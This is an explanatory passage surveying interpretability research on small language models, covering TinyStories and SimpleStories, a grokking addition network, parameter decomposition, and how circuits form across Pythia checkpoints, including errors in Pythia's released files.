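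Neel Nanda, who worked on both Anthropic studies, later released a set of small models that anyone can download through TransformerLens, his software library for interpretability experiments. The models have one to four layers and come in three variants. One has only attention, one adds MLPs with the common GELU activation function, and one adds MLPs with SoLU, a function intended to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Researchers can vary one design choice at a time, which they cannot do with GPT-2. Comparing one-layer and two-layer models shows what changes when attention heads can work in sequence. Comparing the attention-only and GELU models shows what MLPs add, and comparing the GELU and SoLU models shows how the activation function affects the neurons.

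### Small models that write children's stories

Attention-only models are easy to analyse but write poor text. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, kept the ordinary transformer design but simplified the training data. Models the size of GPT-2 small often become incoherent after a few words, and Eldan and Li suspected that the breadth of the training text was partly to blame. A model trained on simple stories has far fewer facts to store than one trained on Wikipedia, so it can use more of its limited capacity for grammar, word meanings and keeping track of a plot.

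Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Without varied prompts, these models produce very similar stories, so Eldan and Li made a list of about 1,500 simple words and asked for each story to include a verb, noun and adjective chosen from it at random. They also asked for random features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending.

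Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with only one layer, learned to write several consistent paragraphs. Training usually took less than a day on one graphics card. In one of Eldan and Li's prompts, Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is refused. A 2.5-million-parameter model continued the story with Lily asking her mother for a dog again, while a four-layer model with 33 million parameters continued it with Lily asking her father for a cat.

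There's no single correct way to continue a story, so Eldan and Li used GPT-4 to grade their models' writing. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stopped in the middle of a sentence, and had each model finish them. GPT-4 first described the strengths and weaknesses of each continuation, then graded its grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. On one sample prompt, a 28-million-parameter story model wrote a more sensible continuation than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. But the prompt was a children's story, the only kind of text the smaller model had learned to write.

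Eldan and Li also report that the story models are easier to interpret. The models' attention heads divide fairly clearly into those that attend to nearby words and those that attend to words with related meanings, and many MLP neurons respond to words with the same role in a sentence. This makes the models useful for studying grammar or simple reasoning, but they contain too little factual knowledge for studying how a model recalls who wrote a book.

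A model trained on a narrow dataset can also learn that dataset's quirks. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". The dataset also has duplicates, corrupted characters, some graphic violence and no labels for topic or style. In a one-layer model trained on it, the strongest unusual connection between two tokens ran from the start of a text to "once". Corrupted characters accounted for roughly 6–10% of the unusually strong connections. A researcher studying this model could mistake an effect of the dataset for a general property of language models.

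Finke and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write their replacement, SimpleStories, which contains about two million stories in English and another two million in Japanese. Each prompt specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature, as well as the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of the English stories. The prompts also provide labels, but their quality is uneven. GPT-4o mini could recover a story's topic from the text 49% of the time but its style only 14.5% of the time.

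The SimpleStories models have 1.25 to 35 million parameters and scored higher overall than the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. However, much of the improvement came from a smaller vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which raised the 35-million-parameter model's coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100. GPT models both wrote the training stories and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect a bias toward a familiar style. The model sizes also aren't directly comparable, because Eldan and Li's figure of 33 million excludes the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Finke and colleagues include them and count 68 million parameters in the same model.

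### An addition network with a known algorithm

Researchers can explain a much larger share of a model if its task has an exact mathematical answer. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network first memorized its training examples. After much more training, it suddenly began to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking.

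The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Writing $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, it represents each input $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

For each possible answer $c$, the network computes a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder.

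The same method is easier to follow with 5 in place of 113. One step is then 72°. To add 3 and 4, the network represents them as 216° and 288°:

| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (216°) | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 4 (288°) | 0.309 | −0.951 |

The first identity gives $(-0.809)(0.309) - (-0.588)(-0.951) \approx -0.809$, and the second gives about 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. The answers 0 to 4 score −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809, so the network outputs 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

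With 113 possible answers, a single value of $k$ gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of $k$. Different wrong answers score close to 1 for each value, so only the correct answer scores highly for all five.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track its development separately from the network's accuracy. The trigonometric mechanism developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. That accuracy then rose sharply as training removed what the network had memorized. A model's behaviour can therefore improve abruptly even when the mechanism behind it developed gradually. But language models have no comparable formula that researchers could use to decide what to look for.

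### Testing new methods on small models

Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a small model whose mechanism is known. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights rather than its activations. On a toy model with an induction head, the method recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 small, they found parts associated with concepts such as "golf" and "basketball", but had no complete account of the model to check them against.

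Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $u_c$. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token. During training, the method weakens the supposedly unimportant pieces in many combinations and penalizes any change in the model's output. It chooses some combinations at random and others to change the output as much as possible. Testing different combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out, so removing both may leave the output unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it.

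The team split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 remained in use, and on average only 205 were active at each token. Many pieces in attention layers span several heads, whereas the GPT-2 circuits described earlier treat each head as a unit.

The decomposition does not reproduce the model perfectly. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The decomposition has a loss of 2.72 with all the pieces at full strength, but 2.99 when the team scales each piece by its estimated importance. The original model reached that higher loss after 9.4% of its training. The team also searched for the most damaging ways to weaken the unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original model's outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but pieces labelled unimportant can still have large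 effects in some combinations.

Researchers can also make the model simpler. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They removed everything a model did not need for a particular task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss, and the team could often explain what each part did. However, models of the same size performed worse with fewer connections. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

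Guide Labs makes a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling, interpretable in a different sense. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Steerling passes its internal vectors through a layer of labelled concepts before choosing its output. The company reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The labels help a user see which concepts contributed to an answer. But the concept layer comes after the main transformer, so it does not by itself explain how the earlier layers arrived at those concepts.

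## Pythia: one training recipe at many sizes

A finding about a tiny model trained on stories may not hold in a model a hundred times larger. To test whether it does, researchers need models that differ in size and as little else as possible. EleutherAI trained Pythia for such comparisons, and Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency across sizes over the best performance from each model.

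### What the models share and how they differ

Pythia's main suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The eight models in each series were meant to receive the same text in the same order. Every batch contained 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, regardless of model size.

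| Model | Parameters outside the vocabulary tables | Layers | Entries in the residual stream | Heads per layer | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| 1B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 1.2B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 2.5B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 |
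| 6.9B | 6.4B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 |

Several things still change with size. The learning rate falls as the models grow, and the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M one. Each head is 64 entries wide in the three smallest models, 256 in the 1B model and 80 in the 2.8B model (the fourth column divided by the number of heads). If a circuit uses fewer heads in the 1B model than in the 410M model, the wider heads may be the reason. The vocabulary tables, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, take up nearly three quarters of the 70M model's parameters but only a small part of the 12B model's. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring size by the parameters outside these tables.

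Pythia's layers also differ from the standard layer described earlier, in which the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention heads have added to it. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP read the same input:

$$h'' = h + \text{Attention}(h) + \text{MLP}(h).$$

A head's output therefore cannot reach an MLP until the next layer. A mechanism in which a head moves information and an MLP then processes it can fit into one layer of GPT-2 but needs two in Pythia. Earlier work had reported that this parallel design hurts performance in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues used it at every size, and their models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

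The shared batch size also departed from common practice, because developers usually train small models on smaller batches. In the first version of the suite, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained on batches twice as large as the others, and the learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero instead of to a tenth of its peak. EleutherAI then retrained all the models with consistent settings and replaced the public files on 31 March 2023. Earlier studies may describe the first version, now called v0, and some use older names, such as 125M for the 160M model. Training both series twice took 544,280 hours of computing time on A100 graphics cards.

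Deduplication reduced the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion, but it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. Training covers about 300 billion tokens, so models trained on the deduplicated copy reach the end of the text after roughly 98,700 steps and start again, while models trained on the original never finish a full pass. Researchers can isolate the effect of deduplication by comparing checkpoints from before the repetition begins.

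### From a training sequence to a checkpoint

Each training step uses one batch of $1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152$ tokens. Over 143,000 steps this comes to 299,892,736,000 tokens, usually rounded to 300 billion. The 154 checkpoints are the untrained model, the ten early ones and the 143 saved every thousand steps. Each checkpoint on the Hugging Face Hub has a name such as "step3000", according to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 70m*.

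Because the order is known, a researcher can work out which checkpoints came after a given piece of text. Let $n$ be a sequence's position in the training order, counting from zero, and let $S$ be the set of saved steps. Then

$$b = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{1{,}024} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{first checkpoint} = \min\{s \in S : s \ge b + 1\},$$

where $b$ is the number of complete batches before the one that contains the sequence. Take the sequence at position 50,000,000. Dividing by 1,024 gives 48,828.125, so $b$ is 48,828, and the model trains on the sequence as it moves from step 48,828 to step 48,829. The first checkpoint that has seen it is step 49,000, and the last that has not is step 48,000. To look for the effect of that sequence, the researcher would compare these two.

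Small counting errors matter near a checkpoint. The sequence at position 1,023,999 is the last one used in training before the step 1,000 checkpoint. The next sequence is used one step later, so the first checkpoint trained on it is step 2,000. For models trained on the deduplicated copy, the formula covers only the first pass through the data, and about 45% of that text is repeated in a second pass.

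EleutherAI provides the tokenized training data and a tool for viewing individual batches. It advises researchers to download this data rather than tokenize the Pile again, because that could change the order. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the training code shuffled the documents and then packed them into sequences, so one sequence can contain the end of one document and the start of another. Li (2026) notes in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* that the preshuffled version is a single continuous stream with no document boundaries. Researchers therefore have to search for a particular document by its tokens rather than its name.

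Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are also too coarse for some questions. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models do worse than chance on the IOI task early in training. To locate the low point, the Hugging Face user teys7007 trained a new 160M model, saved it every 50 steps through this period, and found it at step 2,850 (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*). The new run has its own seed, so the exact step may differ in EleutherAI's model.

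### Retraining with different pronouns

Biderman and colleagues used the training record in three case studies. Later sections cover two of them, on memorization and on how often terms occur in the training text. In the third, they changed the training text to test whether its pronouns affect a model's gender bias.

The team repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7%, of training for the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, starting from saved checkpoints. Each model received the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. For the 1.4B model, the team also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%, with the same change. The team restored the optimizer's state as well as the weights, because resuming training properly also requires the running averages that the optimizer uses in each update.

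The team measured bias with two benchmarks. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to jobs in a stereotypical way. In one prompt, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model must choose whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always makes the stereotypical choice, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model predicts the words of the more stereotypical sentence better.

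Every retrained model made fewer stereotypical choices on WinoBias than the original. The 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring the opposite answers. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which were initially more biased. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped only slightly, so the change in bias did not come from a general loss of ability.

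This is a causal test because the original and retrained models had the same training up to the point where the team resumed it, and after that their training differed only in the pronouns. If the team had compared models trained on two different corpora, differences in topic, writing style and text order could also have affected the result. If the team had known the data but not its order, it could have changed the pronouns but could not have kept the rest of the final stretch of training the same.

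The test would be stronger with another control, a model that resumed training on unchanged text. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison only with the original models. Resumed runs can drift from the original for reasons unrelated to the data. Li restarted the deduplicated 70M model from step 0 on the deduplicated Pile, and after 1,000 steps the cosine similarity between the new weights and the published ones was 0.93, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Li had fewer graphics cards than EleutherAI, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Drift over the last 7% of training may be much smaller, because the learning rate is low by then, but measuring it would take a run on unchanged text.

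It is also unclear how much the models' associations with particular jobs changed. The retraining text contained far more feminine pronouns than the original, so a model could have learned to prefer "her" everywhere. If half the jobs in the test are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5 and appears unbiased. A general preference for "her" can't explain the 6.9B model's reversal, but it could explain part of the fall in the smaller models' scores. The CrowS-Pairs results are weaker evidence because the scores fluctuate during training. Van der Wal and colleagues later found large differences between seeds on such measures and suspect that the benchmarks are unreliable.

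### PolyPythias: ten runs at each small size

The original Pythia has one training run for each size and version of the data. Biderman and colleagues considered more runs but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. Van der Wal and colleagues limited the cost by using only small models. Their PolyPythias consist of 45 new runs, nine each at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M, all on the standard Pile. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so the new runs add 6,930 checkpoints to those of the five original runs.

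Because the code shuffles documents before packing them, a new seed produces new sequences instead of the same sequences in a new order. A difference between two runs with different seeds could therefore come from the starting parameters, the order of the documents or how the code packed them.

The κ of about 0.5 mentioned earlier comes from comparing each new run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the original run. Cohen's κ corrects the share of matching answers, $p_o$, for the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

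$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If both models choose each of four options equally often, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 would mean that they agree on 62.5%. In the PolyPythias, κ rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to its final level by step 10,000. This may be because models early in training rely heavily on how common each word is, which is nearly the same in every run, and only later learn to use context in ways that differ between runs.

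Runs with different seeds agree only moderately on answers, but other measurements are much more consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the models' internal vectors. At every size, the classifiers improved quickly between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, with little variation between seeds. Two runs can therefore develop similar linguistic information on a similar schedule and still answer many questions differently. For a circuit study, one seed may be enough to estimate when an ability appears, but not to establish which answers the model will get right.

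Van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracy of every run on four benchmarks with the average for its size. Only two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the ten 410M runs, were more than two standard deviations away. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden increases in training loss. A researcher who had trained only seed 3 would have had no ordinary 410M run to compare it with. Researchers still can't make this comparison for sizes above 410M, because each has only one run on the standard Pile.

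The final checkpoint is also not always the best one to study. In the PolyPythias, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M. Biderman and colleagues report a similar decline in the original suite's standard 160M model, which answered 36.8% of LAMBADA questions correctly at step 93,000 but 32.8% at the end of training, while the 12B model improved from 68.4% to 70.5%. Researchers attribute the decline to small models' vectors, which have too few entries to represent the best predictions over a large vocabulary.

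### Errors in the released files

Pythia's value as a controlled experiment depends on each file containing the weights its name indicates. Some files for two of the middle sizes contain the wrong weights.

EleutherAI trained the 1B model in bf16 because of a loss spike late in training, and the other models in fp16, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Both are 16-bit number formats, but bf16 covers a wider range of values and rounds each one more coarsely. One of the 1B model's checkpoints is also wrong. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, found that the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, as expected, while those at step 116,000 appear to come from a different run. A researcher who plots a property of the 1B model over training could mistake this bad checkpoint for a sudden change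 in the model.

The 2.8B model has more serious problems. Li examined the current files for the version trained on the standard Pile. In two of the three file formats, every checkpoint contains the same weights, which closely resemble those of the finished deduplicated model. In the third, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step. A researcher who used these files to study the effect of deduplication would be comparing the deduplicated model with itself.

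In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found duplicates in the same model by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every checkpoint. Xun also cites a user's March 2026 report in EleutherAI's repository that describes identical weights only from step 0 to step 6,300. The accounts differ on how many checkpoints are duplicates. Li wrote that EleutherAI was correcting the files, so copies downloaded earlier may still contain the errors.

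Comparing hashes quickly catches exact duplicates, but it would not catch the 1B model's faulty checkpoint, whose weights differ from all the others. To find an error like that, a researcher can measure the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and look for a jump away from the training path and back.

Separately, Li suspected that EleutherAI had trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the standard Pile by mistake. Li resumed training from step 0 on each version of the data and measured how far the new weights were from the published ones. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 with the standard Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated one. Training on the standard Pile also gave closer weights in every other setup that tested both. Li used the deduplicated 70M model as a control, and there the deduplicated Pile gave closer weights, with a distance of 113 after 1,000 steps, compared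 with 122 for the standard Pile. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive" because no run reproduced the published weights exactly.

If Li is right, looking up the deduplicated 2.8B model's training sequences in the deduplicated data gives the wrong text. Memorization studies that include this model would then test it on sequences from the wrong point in training. Using the v0 files partly avoids both problems. Li found no errors in the v0 versions of the 2.8B model, and EleutherAI's later changes to batch size and learning rate did not apply to that size. But v0 lacks checkpoints before step 1,000 and is a separate training run.

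### The Pile's legal status and Pythia's age

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the Pile partly because it was freely available. But the Pile includes Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In August 2023, the site that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance, and the original download links for the full Pile later stopped working. Researchers can still use the tokenized copies that EleutherAI made for Pythia, but these raise the same copyright questions because anyone can convert the tokens back into text. Studies that trace a Pythia model's behaviour to its training text need the data to stay online, although the model's weights can be used without it.

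Pythia's abilities are also limited by the standards of 2026. Without examples in the prompt, the 12B model scores 31.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions where guessing gives about 25%, and 22.4% on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test where it does no better than chance. It does much better on simpler tests, such as SciQ, another set of science questions, where it scores 90.2%. All the models were trained mainly on English text, and none had post-training. Researchers can use them to study how a model predicts a repeated name or recalls a common fact, but a failure to find a reasoning mechanism in Pythia is little evidence about models that can reason.

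## What Pythia's checkpoints show about how circuits and features form

Pythia models are too weak for studying reasoning, but nearly all of them learn simple tasks such as indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers have used the checkpoints to find out when the circuits for such tasks appear and whether their attention heads keep the same roles until the end of training.

### Finding a circuit at each checkpoint

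Path patching, the method used to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, needs separate runs for each attention head, which is too slow for hundreds of checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used a faster method to find circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Task | Normal prompt | Right answer | Corrupted prompt | Examples |
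|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | John gives Mary a drink | "Mary", not "John" | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" | 70 |
| Greater-than | A war lasts from 1732 to "17" | Any number above 32 | The start year ends in 01 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 |

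The method treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. Activation patching would take a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching instead estimates, for all edges at once, how much the loss on the task would change if each edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt:

$$\Delta L \approx (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}.$$

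Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts, and $x_v$ is the input to component $v$. The gradient $\partial L/\partial x_v$ is the rate at which the loss changes with that input, and a single backward pass computes it for every component.

This estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate. Suppose the loss stays flat for the first half of the change from the normal value to the corrupted one and then rises by 2. The gradient at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0 even though the edge matters. Tigges and colleagues therefore used a variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient at $m$ points between the normal and corrupted inputs:

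$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{point } k}.$$

Some of these points lie in the second half, where the loss is rising, so the edge now gets a high score.

The team ranked edges by the size of their scores and searched for the smallest set, up to 5% of all edges, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when the other edges carried corrupted values. It did not run the GPT-2 study's completeness test, which takes a lot of computation, so a circuit could pass the 80% threshold and still omit backup heads. Circuits from the earliest checkpoints also mean little, because the model has almost no performance to preserve at that stage.

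### When heads appear and how long they keep their roles

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, in line with what Olsson and colleagues found in other transformers. The greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. These times are approximate because Pythia has only three checkpoints in that range, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

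Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the IOI task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same rate as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how quickly the heads can form, whatever the model's size. They did not look for circuits in the two largest models because of the cost, so they could not check this in the models where learning slowed. The shared training data may also explain the similar timing. If models first learn whatever is useful most often, those trained on the same text should learn the same things at about the same time.

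Individual heads often lost their roles. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head weakened near the end of training while another head took over. Even so, performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the team divided the IOI circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and producing the answer. At each checkpoint, the team classified the heads again and calculated how much of the total effect at each step came from heads of the expected types. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the same kinds of heads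 continue to produce most of the effect, but in some steps nearly half of it may come from heads the team could not classify.

The circuit was similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 160M model had no duplicate-token heads. Copy suppression helps performance in Pythia, whereas it hurts performance in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the copy suppression heads act, and the heads mainly make the name that occurs more often less likely, which is the wrong answer.

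Larger models also used more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With at most six model sizes, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Where circuits grew with model size, more heads shared each role, so ablating a single head in a large model may have little effect.

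### From timing to cause

In Pythia's checkpoints, name-mover heads and performance on indirect object identification (IOI) appear together. As with induction heads and in-context learning, the timing alone does not show that one causes the other. Tigges and colleagues also use patching to show that these heads contribute to the answer once they exist, but some other component could have been the last one the model needed to perform the task.

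In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used timing during training to choose attention heads, then tested those heads. They studied ambiguous nouns such as "lamb", which means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For pairs of sentences containing the same noun, they measured how well the distance between the model's internal vectors for the noun predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Pythia-14M nearly reached its final score on this measure by step 2,000. Over training, the score rose as two heads in one layer attended more from the noun to the word before it.

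Those heads might simply attend to the previous token, whatever it is. To test this, Rivière and Trott put extra words between the adjective and the noun. The heads in the 14M model performed poorly after such changes, but several heads in the 410M model still attended to the adjective. Ablating the chosen heads made the models worse at distinguishing meanings, especially the 14M model, so the heads do contribute to the ability, though in the smaller model they seem to rely on a narrow cue.

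Dahiya and Blondin investigated an early period in training when Pythia does worse than chance on the IOI task. At step 2,000, the 160M model preferred the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts. The model was still getting better at predicting text in general, with its loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also occurred in all nine extra 160M runs from PolyPythias, where accuracy fell to 27.7% on average, so it is not specific to one random seed.

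Dahiya and Blondin suspected that the models learn to copy the repeated name before they learn to suppress it. They looked for heads that made the answer worse at the low point, and found 21 such heads among the 144 in the 160M model. On new prompts, they replaced the output of each such head with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated, which removed the information about the particular prompt without inserting another name. The logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. When they changed only the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name, so the heads were copying.

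At the low point, the head that best suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160M model gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and was 93% at the end of training. To test whether this head could correct the error, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model at the low point and left the other weights unchanged. They did the same with the corresponding heads in the 410M and 1B models.

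| Model | Lowest accuracy | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Share of the eventual improvement | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Step 2,000 | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35% | 69% |
| 410M | Step 2,000 | −0.70 | 1.88 | 68% | 89% |
| 1B | Step 1,000 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 41% | 81% |

At every model size, one head was enough to raise performance from below chance to well above chance. The head was only part of the mechanism, since two of the three models still lacked most of their eventual improvement, and the finished 160M model still had 78% accuracy after the same head was removed.

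These experiments explain why the models make the error at step 2,000, but not why training produces copying before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training text. Dahiya and Blondin note that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training. Olsson and colleagues made a change of this kind to the attention mechanism, and induction heads formed earlier as a result.

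The full account of copying and suppression covers only the three Pythia models in the table. In larger Pythia models and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, Dahiya and Blondin found only a related reversal, in which disrupting the model's internal state at the second mention of the name helps early in training and hurts later. In OLMo, the early benefit was very small, at 0.04 logits.

### Induction circuits in three 1B-class models

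All of the models Tigges and colleagues studied share one architecture and one corpus. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Xu tested about ten checkpoints of each model on random sequences in which a pair of tokens appeared and the first token then appeared again. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the correct earlier position at least 50 times as strongly as to a baseline.

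Induction circuits formed within about the first 2% of training in all three models. In OLMo, the circuit appeared at the 23-billion-token checkpoint, later than in Pythia. OLMoE already had one at 20 billion tokens, but that is its first public checkpoint, so the circuit could have formed much earlier.

Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text regardless of content. In OLMo, the share of such heads jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, but it rose more gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. Induction and attention sinks therefore need not form in a single transition. Xu lists the corpus as the difference between Pythia and OLMo, but OLMo also has twice as many heads per layer, a different transformer design and ten times as much training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the corpus.

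The heads in the induction circuit changed a great deal. At early checkpoints, the circuit already contained about two thirds of the heads in the final circuit. But it also contained heads that later dropped out, so only about one third of the heads in either circuit were in both. For example, if the early circuit has 15 heads and the final circuit has 9, with 6 in common, the early circuit contains two thirds of the final heads, but the two circuits share only 6 of 18 distinct heads.

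Xu then ablated the heads that had dropped out. Those that had become attention sinks no longer affected induction, but those that had become duplicate-token heads still did. A head can therefore contribute to the circuit even if it fails a test based on its attention pattern. Tigges and colleagues also used functional tests to classify heads, so part of the turnover they report may come from heads that changed how they contribute rather than stopped contributing.

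### Comparing features with a crosscoder

Attention heads have fixed positions, so a researcher can look at the same head at two checkpoints. But direction 500 in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one checkpoint has no connection with direction 500 in an SAE trained on another. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints together.

The crosscoder takes the vector $x_c$ that each checkpoint $c$ computes for the same token, combines them into one list of feature activations $f$, and uses that list to reconstruct every vector:

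$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = D_c f + b_c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrices $E_c$ and $D_c$, but all checkpoints share $f$. Training penalizes reconstruction errors, and it also penalizes each active feature in proportion to the length of its directions in $D_c$. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the last checkpoint, its directions for the earlier ones shrink towards zero.

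Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this method to the middle layer of Pythia 1B. They chose checkpoints at about 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three checkpoints at a time. The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion, then stayed roughly constant.

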